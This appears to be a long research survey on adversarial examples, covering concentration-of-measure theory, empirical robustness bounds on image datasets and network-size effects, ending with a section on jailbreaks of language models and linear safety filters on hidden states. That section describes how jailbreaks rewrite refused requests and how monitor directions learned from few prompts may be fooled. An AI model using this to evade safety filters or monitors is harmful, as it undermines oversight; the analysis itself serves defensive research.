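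Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) relaxed the conditions on width in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, allowing any width subexponential in d for smooth activations. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), later work removed the width restrictions for fully connected networks and extended the existence result to convolutional ones.

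These proofs make no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, so they apply even to data that a robust classifier could separate easily. They still use concentration of measure, but apply it to the weights. In high dimensions, almost all weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to random rotations instead of images.

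However, a random network has learned nothing. In the two-cloud mixture, a random weight vector's alignment with μ is of order 1/√d, and training increases it. Frei and colleagues therefore argue that results on random weights can't explain adversarial examples in trained networks. Daniely and Schacham did attack trained networks in a small experiment on odd and even MNIST digits rescaled to length 28. For most images they found an adversarial example within a few units, while the theory for random weights gives a distance of ‖x‖₂/√d = 1. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for that reason.

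## Whether image data are concentrated enough

Concentration of measure can explain the vulnerability of image classifiers only if the distribution of images is concentrated at the perturbation sizes attackers use. Researchers test this on samples of images.

### Searching for the set that grows least

If photographs were strongly concentrated, any set containing 5% of them would include most of the others after a small enlargement. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) looked for counterexamples by searching for a set that contains at least a given share of the images and gains as few as possible when enlarged by ε. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that errs only on the set that gains the fewest has the lowest robust error that concentration allows at its standard error.

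The search has to exclude complicated sets. A set of a few hundred isolated sample images would gain almost nothing from enlargement, because the other sample images are far away, but new photographs might lie much closer. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore used a union of T balls for l2 attacks and, for l-infinity attacks, everything outside T boxes, which the algorithm draws around clusters of the most densely packed images. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if T and the sample grow together, with at least T⁴ images. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results did not hold for new images.

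Limiting the shapes of the sets makes photographs look more concentrated than they are, since a set outside the family might grow less. Choosing the set that grows least on a particular sample has the opposite effect. In one CIFAR-10 search, the chosen set grew to 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the held-out ones. Measuring growth on held-out images largely removes this second bias, although the researchers also used those images to choose T. Apart from sampling noise, the held-out figures are therefore upper limits on the robust error that concentration makes unavoidable.

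Prescott and colleagues repeated the search with half-spaces, because their growth is easy to compute and the search needs far fewer samples. The algorithm tries the main directions of variation in the images and raises the weights to different powers, which can shift the weight towards a few pixels. The table gives the share of held-out points in the enlarged set under l-infinity budgets. For the images, pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

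| Data | Minimum share before enlargement | Budget | Enlarged set, boxes | Enlarged set, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, d = 784, σ = 1 | 5% | 1 | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

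The exact value for the Gaussian is 26.0%, so searching over half-spaces came much closer to it than searching over boxes, which was far off. On the images, too, searching over half-spaces found sets that grow much less than those found with boxes.

Trained networks have robust errors far above these limits. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with a leading adversarially trained network from 2018, which had a standard error of 12.7% on CIFAR-10 and a robust error of 53.0% at a budget of 8/255. At a similar standard error, the boxes gave a limit of 29.2%. On MNIST at 0.3, the network's robust error of 10.7% was close to the boxes' limit of 8.3%, but half-spaces gave a limit of 1.8% at nearly the same standard error, so the boxes had understated the possible room for improvement. Under l2 attacks on MNIST with a budget of about 1.5, the most robust network of the time had a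 robust error of 20%, compared with a limit of 2.1%.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on these datasets. The evidence is strong, because a better search could only lower the limits. But this evidence does not prove that anyone can train a classifier that reaches them. The hypothetical classifier gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen set, and no known training method produces it.

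### Taking the labels into account

The set that grows least may not resemble the errors of any trained classifier, as in the earlier example of the half-space at the far end of a Gaussian cloud. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans tried to correct for this by searching only among sets of images that people find ambiguous.

Label uncertainty can be estimated from CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is one minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another label is equally popular, and 2 when everyone chooses the same other label. The average over all test images is below 0.1. Among the images that leading robust networks got wrong, the average was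 between 0.17 and 0.23.

Zhang and Evans then required the error set to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with a standard error of 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 90% to 82%. The best trained network in their comparison, published in 2021, reached 66%, so its robust error was still about 16 points above the estimated minimum.

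The 82% figure does not limit every classifier, since one whose errors fell on clearer images could do better. The search also used unions of cubes chosen with only 5,000 images, so a better search might raise the figure. Ambiguity explains some errors, but when an adversarially trained network declined to classify the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

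### Transport bounds on a finite sample

The optimal-transport bound, which pairs inputs from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other, does not require assuming a standard error. Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for classes from CIFAR-10. But Pal, Sulam and Vidal's *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) points out that such calculations treat the images in the dataset as the entire distribution, so the results may not hold for new photographs.

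Estimates of the minimum robust error from sample images are too low on average, because the images have fewer close neighbours in a sample than in the full distribution, so fewer of them can be paired. The Gaussian mixture is an extreme example. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, σ = 1, d = 3,072 and an l2 budget of 1, the true minimum is 2.3%. Two samples from different classes are typically 79 apart, and even among thousands of samples no two would be within 2 of each other, as pairing requires, so the sample estimate would be zero.

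A large transport estimate would therefore be good evidence that vulnerability is unavoidable, but a small one is weak evidence either way. For l-infinity attacks on images, Prescott and colleagues describe the transport bound as close to zero and so uninformative. In a related calculation, Pal and colleagues used the distances between CIFAR-10 test images to show that a robust classifier exists for that finite set. Their result has the same limitation, because a classifier could memorise the labels of well-separated images.

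### Small volume and separate classes

Pal and colleagues also proved that a robust classifier requires at least one class to occupy very little volume. They scale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ under an l2 budget ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a set S with

volume of S ≤ C · exp(−dε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. When the classes are balanced, every class satisfies a similar condition, with δ multiplied by the number of classes.

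In the proof, S is the set of points in the region assigned to the class that lie at least ε from its boundary. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of enlarged sets, shows that S contains at most a fraction (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

This condition is weaker than it sounds. At this dimension, a ball of radius 0.99 also fills only 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the unit ball's volume. Pal and colleagues assume that no allowed perturbation leaves the unit ball, so all the data already lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε. The theorem improves on this only by using C, the volume assigned to one class, instead of the volume of the whole ball.

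They call such distributions "concentrated", although this is a different property from concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer word "localised". A narrow Gaussian cloud has both properties.

Their second theorem bounds the robust error when the classes are well separated. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns the points within ε of each set to that set's class and resolves any overlaps. In the Gaussian mixture with ‖μ‖₂ = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 1, two half-spaces that start at a distance of 1 on either side of the midpoint give δ = γ = 2.3%. The theorem therefore guarantees a robust error of at most 4.6%, twice the true optimum. The half-spaces have infinite volume, so the guarantee depends on the separation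 between the classes and does not require the sets to be small. Nobody has measured this separation directly for photographs, though Pal and colleagues argue that a small change is unlikely to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat.

### The same images at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation and vulnerability in three image collections. They shrank the images to several sizes to vary the number of pixels while keeping the content the same. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

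To estimate the volume of a class, they drew a box around its images, aligned with the images' main directions of variation. They report λ = −ln(volume)/d, where d is the dimension, so the volume is e^(−λd) when the whole cube has volume 1. The volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ stayed constant, but λ also rose. Between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, its average over classes increased from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

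These values make the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues too weak to explain real attacks. With λ = 0.8, its bound gives no information until the mean squared change per coordinate is about 0.25, or half the range of a typical coordinate. Successful attacks usually needed a mean squared change between a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

The exact rate of shrinkage is less certain. A box encloses more volume than the images inside it occupy, which makes λ too small. But too few images make the box too thin in some directions, which makes λ too large. A box in 27,648 dimensions needs at least that many images, so the researchers generated 30,000 or more per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. Even if all 30,000 were independent, having so few images would raise λ by about 0.4 at 96 × 96 for data with equal Gaussian noise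 in every direction, compared with 0.03 at 32 × 32. This is too small to explain the whole rise, but the altered copies are far from independent.

A small volume is also weak evidence about robustness by itself. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of digits by duplicating pixels, the enlarged images occupied zero volume in the higher-dimensional cube, but the classification problem was unchanged.

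Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 models that they had trained on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. The models combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, including adversarial training. For each model, they found the mean squared change per coordinate needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this value for the most robust model at each image size, in millionths, with the corresponding l2 length in brackets.

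| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 (2.9) | 100 (2.2) | 74 (3.8) | 43 (4.6) |
| Food-30 | 315 (2.0) | 149 (2.7) | 87 (4.1) | 57 (5.2) |
| ResynthDB | 71 (0.9) | 38 (1.4) | 6.5 (1.1) | 3.3 (1.3) |

From the smallest image size to the largest, the required mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB. The l2 length of the perturbation rose, so larger images would look harder to attack under a fixed l2 budget. The mean squared change is the fairer measure because it stays the same when an image and its perturbation are enlarged together, whereas the l2 length grows by a factor of 6.25 over this range.

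Forcing a particular wrong answer required, on average, 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack, but the trend was the same. From the smallest size to the largest, the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 for Food-30, but rose slightly for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that the ratio approaches 1 as the dimension grows, if class densities stay bounded and every answer covers a fixed share of the cube. Their volume measurements suggest that the density condition fails for real images.

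Extra weights did not cause the trend. The three convolutional designs have the same number of weights at every image size, and the fourth resizes every image to 224 × 224 for a fixed network. The number of training images was also constant, so d/n rose 39-fold, and a shortage of data relative to dimension remains a possible cause. Adversarial training may also have been weaker on larger images. It used 200 steps of size 0.01. If the steps were normalised, as is usual, they could move an image of any size by at most 2 in l2 norm. But models trained without adversarial training showed the same trend.

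Higher resolution also doesn't force a classifier to be this vulnerable. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a 64 × 64 classifier. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared size of a perturbation. Apart from small differences in how the images were shrunk, an attacker on Food-30 would then need a change of about 315 millionths instead of 87. The classifier would lose some standard accuracy, which was generally lower on small images. At perturbation budgets where this loss is smaller than the gain in robustness, the additional vulnerability is excess robust error, not part of the Bayes-optimal minimum.

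Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the trend might come from high-dimensional geometry interacting with the data, or from the design of the networks.

### Predicting adversarial errors from random noise

Ford and colleagues took measurements on noisy copies and also asked whether errors under random noise predict how far a clean photograph is from the nearest adversarial error. If the boundary near the photograph is flat and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability p, the half-space formula gives a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(p).

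For most test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the errors that Ford and colleagues found by attack were near the distance predicted by this formula. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Two individual cases show how rough the match can be:

- On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The predicted distance was 0.246, and an attack aimed at that answer succeeded at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024.
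- On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.04 produced the answer "frog", and the attack succeeded at 0.159. Ford and colleagues give an error rate of 0.21% and a predicted distance of 0.081, but these do not match. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate, while 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%.

Attacks give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. The formula for a clean photograph is also an empirical regularity and does not follow from isoperimetry, which bounds the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error. A network could in principle misclassify 1% of noisy copies yet make no errors close to the original.

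An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the pattern. It was more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary network, but less accurate under noise with σ = 0.3 (78% compared with 97%). It appears to round each pixel towards black or white, so its decision boundary is far from flat.

Where the formula works, a modest error rate under noise is enough to produce small adversarial distances, even if the decision boundary is not unusual. That error rate depends on training. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The noise was equally concentrated around the training and test images, so concentration cannot explain the difference.

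### Human vision as evidence

Pal and colleagues cite humans as an example of a classifier that is very, though not perfectly, robust to l2 perturbations of natural images. If they are right, the Bayes-optimal robust error for such images can't be higher than the human robust error. This counts against any claim that small perturbations must defeat every classifier.

Human robust error is hard to measure, however. An attacker can use a network's gradients to search for its worst perturbation, but can't do the same with a person's visual system. Tests on people therefore use weaker attacks and probably underestimate that error. People also supply the labels for most image datasets, so a mistake that most people make would count as a correct answer.

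Even if people are as robust as they seem, this would show only that a robust classifier exists, not that a network could learn one from 50,000 labelled images. The argument also applies only to tasks people do well. It is little help with ResynthDB, where robustness fell the most as resolution increased, because there is no reason to think people can reliably tell which of ten generators made an image.

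## Network size and robustness in image classifiers

Several groups have trained image networks that differ mainly in size, which comes close to isolating the effect of overparameterisation. Most found that larger networks resist attacks better.

### Networks trained on unperturbed images

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, used only ordinary training. Their networks were a fully connected network and a convolutional network for MNIST, and a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) for CIFAR-10. They built ten versions of each, from underparameterised to overparameterised, by changing only the width. On MNIST, a fully connected network with one hidden layer has about 795 weights per hidden unit, so about 60 units give it one weight for each of their 48,000 training images.

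The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever a step exceeds the budget. Under both l2 and l-infinity budgets, the larger networks made fewer errors in all three families. Robustness kept improving at sizes where standard accuracy had stopped rising, so better standard accuracy can't fully explain the improvement.

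A failed attack could produce the same pattern. PGD can stall when the loss surface is very flat or very jagged, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Size would therefore seem to improve robustness if PGD stalled more often on large networks, and to reduce it if PGD stalled more often on small ones. Gupta and colleagues suspected that such failures explained the contradictory claims in earlier work. They repeated the measurements with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. They also ran six automated checks for known failures of gradient attacks. AutoAttack gave the same trend, and the checks found no problems. The main weakness is that they used only 1,000 test images, which leaves a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points when half the answers are wrong.

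Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image networks, one CIFAR-10 defence scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but perturbations made for a related network reduced its accuracy to 64.2%. This 7.1-point gap is larger than many of the differences in robust accuracy between networks of different sizes.

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, trained 26 small convolutional networks with roughly 10,000 to a million weights on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose with size and then levelled off. The trend weakened but persisted when Borji divided each network's results by its standard accuracy. Some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones.

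Network size also predicts robustness poorly when the designs differ. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for four networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. After ordinary training, a VGG network with 138 million weights and a DenseNet with 25 million had standard accuracies within a percentage point of each other, but under attack with a budget of 0.25, the VGG was 41% accurate and the DenseNet 57%. Within one design, doubling the width of a ResNet raised accuracy under attack from 46% to 51%.

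Ordinary training gives no protection against the larger perturbations used in most CIFAR-10 comparisons. The undefended network on RobustBench has around 700 weights per training image and a standard accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy under an l-infinity budget of 8/255 is 0.0%. If size makes such networks more robust, it can only do so at smaller budgets.

### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

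The best-known contrary result concerns adversarial training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained CIFAR-10 networks to minimise

ordinary loss + λ · (largest increase in loss that an attack within the budget can cause).

The multiplier λ sets how strongly training penalises sensitivity to attack. Robust accuracy requires that the network classify the original image correctly and that no perturbation within the budget change its answer. Perturbation stability is the share of images that meet the second requirement. It corresponds to the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example, so a network that always gives the same answer has perfect stability.

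The table shows their results for a 34-layer network under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They trained it with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output when the input is perturbed.

| Width factor | Standard accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best robust accuracy (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 48.0% (9) |
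| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% (12) |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% (18) |

At λ = 6, the widest network was the most accurate and the least stable, and its robust accuracy was no better than that of the network half as wide. Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one, which hides the benefit of width. When λ was tuned separately for each width, robust accuracy rose with each increase in width.

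Wu, Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the lower stability. They prove that when training barely changes the weights, the slope of the loss is at most of order √(width × depth). This is only an upper bound, so it does not show that the slope grows with width. Their measurements are better evidence, since wider networks generally had steeper losses during adversarial training.

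### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

Large networks have done better under adversarial training from the start. According to Wu, Chen and colleagues, Madry and colleagues found in 2018 that making a CIFAR-10 network ten times wider significantly improved both standard and robust accuracy. Madry and colleagues reasoned that a decision boundary has to be more complicated to avoid a whole region around each image than to separate only the images themselves. Their network scores 44.0% on RobustBench under an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

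In 2020, Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls during training even as the training loss keeps improving. Standard accuracy remains stable, so monitoring it alone would miss the problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues traced the drop in robust accuracy mainly to declining perturbation stability. Stopping training early limits the damage, and Rice and colleagues' network scores 53.4% on RobustBench.

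In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call synthetic data arguably the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, is trained on the CIFAR-10 training set and produces millions of similar images. The classifier is then trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues measured how much synthetic training images help when the network and the length of training are fixed. They used a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 56.9% when trained on only the 50,000 real images, 73.8% when 90% of the training images were synthetic and drawn from a pool of 50 million, and 73.6% when all were synthetic. Some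 of the 17-point gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, because they did not stop training early.

Robust accuracy still rises with network size when extra data are available. RobustBench lists four networks from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), all trained with a million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 56.7% for an 18-layer ResNet, 60.7% for a 28-layer WideResNet, and 64.2% for a 70-layer WideResNet with 267 million weights. A network about 50% larger than that scored only 0.4 points higher.

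### Fitted trends

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data together. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. In nearly all runs, the network saw each image only once. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with

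loss = A/N^α + B/n^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, n is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The loss mixes standard and robust performance, and Bartoldson and colleagues convert it to robust accuracy in a separate step.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but shrinking one term does not remove the other. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × n, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. With high-quality images, the best use of ten times the computing power is to roughly triple both the network size and the number of images. With the poorest images, the fit implies that more of the computing power should go to network size.

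This trade-off explains how a smaller network can be more robust than a larger one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights with the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network trained on more images and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger one.

Wu, Song and colleagues also found that, for vision transformers, using a larger network and training for longer gave similar gains. Their base network reached 71.3%. Switching to a larger network, which took about three times as long per training step, raised this to 72.2%, and training the base network three times as long raised it to 72.5%. The difference is too small to show which method is better.

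Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that more computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that CIFAR-10 robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their best network used. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks they tested, which reached at most 74%.

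They looked for the cause of the predicted limit in the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify these images. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of those, or about 284 images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Any classifier that agrees with people on these 284 images will be wrong according to the original labels, so its robust error on this test set must be at least 2.8%. The rest of the 727 images are weaker evidence of a limit, since a classifier might still identify an object that people find ambiguous.

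### The highest robust accuracies

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for an l-infinity budget of 8/255 was still the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Wu, Song and colleagues had already reported 75.0% for a large vision transformer trained five times as long as the version that reached 72.2%. Its standard accuracy was 95.8%. Another of their transformers reached 86.1% under an l2 budget of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 97.0%.

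ImageNet comparisons usually use an l-infinity budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reported 56.4% robust accuracy for a convolutional network pretrained on a much larger image collection. Adding 4 million synthetic images had raised its robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%, and a further change to the training method raised it to 56.4%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher robust accuracy, 71%, for a vision transformer with about a billion weights, trained on a web collection of more than a billion images. Network size and training data both increased, so this result does not separate their effects.

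### How the theoretical accounts compare

Adding synthetic images to the CIFAR-10 training data reduces vulnerability by a large margin, as expected if too few samples cause it. But the generator was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs, so its images can't contain information about the distribution beyond those photographs and the generator's built-in assumptions. Ordinary adversarial training must therefore have left much of the available information unused. In the terms of Vilucchio and colleagues, a substantial part of the excess robust error was an algorithmic gap rather than a statistical one.

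A second experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. Without adding images, they trained the same classifier's internal features to match those of a diffusion model that had learned from CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7%, and standard accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%.

More data also helps less if the network stays the same size. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports diminishing gains from extra images for networks whose design limits their Lipschitz constant to 1. Sample size alone does not explain why these gains shrink.

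The law of robustness correctly predicts the direction of the size effect. Gupta and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants from the steepest slopes near test images, and among the fully connected networks and ResNets, the more robust ones had smaller estimates. Their upper bounds on the same constants were too loose to show a trend. But the law applies only to networks that fit noise in their training labels, and size also helps when training gives networks little chance to fit noise. In the runs of Bartoldson and colleagues, which mostly used each image once, the number of weights per image ranged from 0.06 to 63. The fitted formula, in which a larger network always has a lower loss, matched the results closely across this range. Something other than smoother fitting of noise must contribute, perhaps the ability of larger networks to represent the complicated boundary that Madry and colleagues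 described.

The random-features result predicts that extra weights do harm when the rest of training stays fixed. In the experiments of Wu, Chen and colleagues, the closest match to this setting is the original form of adversarial training, with λ = 1. Doubling the width from 5 to 10 lowered robust accuracy from 50.9% to 50.1% with λ = 1 and from 53.1% to 52.0% with λ = 1.25, but raised it from 54.1% to 55.8% with λ = 2. So the predicted harm occurs in image networks, but it is small and a stronger penalty reverses it. Random-features models also differ from these networks in having a fixed first layer, which could matter because extra width cannot help them learn better features.

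## Whether the theory carries over to language models and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output that its developers trained it to withhold. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines the attack formally. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would refuse and transforms it into another prompt. The attack succeeds if the response serves the purpose of the original request.

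A jailbreak, like an adversarial perturbation, is a change to an input that causes an error, and its success depends on the original input. But the definition of a jailbreak doesn't limit the size of the change, so the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. The theory of small perturbations therefore applies more directly to some language-model tasks than to others.

### What plays each part in text

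The simplest budget for text is a limit on how many tokens (words or word fragments) the attacker may add or change. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) let attackers append 10 or 25 tokens. If a classifier's score were a sum of one weight per token, an attacker allowed k changes would make the k changes that lower the score most. Language models are not linear in this way, so the attacker has to search for the most damaging changes.

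A model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. An l2 budget would have its usual meaning if an attacker could change embeddings directly. But only a finite number of vectors correspond to real tokens, so someone who can only type cannot make most of these changes. A model that resists all of them has more protection than it needs against small token changes. Howe and colleagues note that finding adversarial examples takes less compute when perturbing a model's internal vectors than when searching over tokens, which could reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. The ordinary pixel budget applies again to models that also accept images.

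The table compares three settings.

| Part of the theory | Text classifier | Linear filter on a model's internal vectors | Jailbreak of a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Number of tokens added or changed | Whatever a change of wording can do to the vector | Usually none |
| Input distribution | Emails or reviews, for example | Vectors computed from prompts | Requests that people make |
| True label | Spam or not, for example | Harmful or harmless | Whether the purpose is harmful |
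| Dimension d | No exact counterpart (text length is closest) | Length of the vector, often 4,096 | No exact counterpart |
| Sample size n | Labelled texts | Labelled prompts, sometimes only 200 | Pretraining text and safety examples |
| Parameter count N | All the model's weights | One weight per coordinate | All the model's weights |

A jailbreak changes the wording of a request but not its harmful purpose. In the Gaussian mixture, this is like moving an input any distance perpendicular to μ, which is a consistent attack as Vilucchio and colleagues define it, but with no budget limiting its size. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, a perfectly aligned linear classifier keeps its error of 0.13%. Every other linear classifier has a robust error of 100%, even with an alignment of 0.999, because a long enough move can push the score past zero. Small improvements in alignment therefore don't help unless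 the classifier ignores irrelevant variation completely.

Some requests are ambiguous. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question, so even an optimal classifier would make some errors. If the purpose of every request were clear from its text, the Bayes-optimal robust error would be zero, and all of a model's vulnerability would be above that minimum. Jailbreak success rates also differ from the error in the Gaussian mixture because they count only errors on harmful requests. A model that refuses everything would have a perfect score, while a classifier that always gives the same answer in the Gaussian mixture is wrong half the time.

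The concentration theorem for the number of changed coordinates assumes that the coordinates are independent, but neighbouring words are not. Even with independent tokens, the theorem would not explain short attacks. If errors have probability 1%, it guarantees that changing about 30 tokens is enough to turn 99% of 100-token texts into errors. Howe and colleagues found a small classifier that failed on nearly every film review after an attacker added only 10 tokens.

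The same model can be underparameterised in pretraining and heavily overparameterised in fine-tuning, because N/n, the number of weights per training example, depends on which stage we count. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, estimate that a pretraining corpus contains more than 10 billion distinct prompts, while the models they consider have between a million and a billion weights. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on 20,000 examples per task, which gives 380 weights per example for the smallest model and 580,000 for the largest.

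### Linear filters on hidden states

The closest match to the Gaussian theory is a linear filter applied to a model's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute while processing a prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction (2024)* defines a refusal direction as the mean hidden state for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones. A linear filter that uses this direction is the averaging classifier, apart from the choice of threshold.

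Such directions sometimes come from very little data. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses (2026)* describes a harm direction built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with a threshold that flags 1% of a pool of 10,000 benign prompts. Suppose the hidden states formed two spherical Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions, with ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1. A direction learned from 200 prompts would have an alignment of 0.55 with the optimal direction. With the threshold midway between the clouds, its standard error would be 4.9%, and its robust error under an l2 budget of 1 would be 26%, compared with a minimum of 2.3%. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so these figures only show how much sampling noise could matter.

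Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, also estimate how the noise varies between directions. At each layer, their weight vector is

S⁻¹(mean for harmful prompts − mean for safe prompts),

where S is the estimated covariance within the classes. If S were exact, these would be the Bayes-optimal weights for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. When d is much larger than n, the estimate is too noisy to invert safely, so they first mix S with a multiple of the identity matrix. Leaving out this step, called shrinkage, cost up to 27 points of F1 when data were scarce. (F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.)

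Shrinkage gives weights of the form (S + τI)⁻¹ times the difference in means. Kumano's optimal weights against l2 attacks have the same form, so shrinkage, which corrects for scarce data, may also make the filter more robust. But Mohammad and Bayazıt set the amount of shrinkage from the data, not from an attack budget.

With more data, sampling noise seems to be a minor problem. Mohammad and Bayazıt learned directions from separate splits of their data, and the cosines between those directions were above 0.97. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of a with the direction that the method would learn from unlimited data, their cosine with each other is about a². So if the splits shared no prompts, each learned direction had a cosine of at least 0.98 with the unlimited-data direction.

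Their complete filter tracks how a prompt's projection onto these directions changes from layer to layer. It reached an F1 of 98.4 on a collection of jailbreak prompts, compared with 96.9 for the best of four separate safety classifiers. The collection was fixed in advance, so nobody had designed its prompts to defeat this filter. The score therefore measures standard performance on data that include attacks, and the robust error could be much higher.

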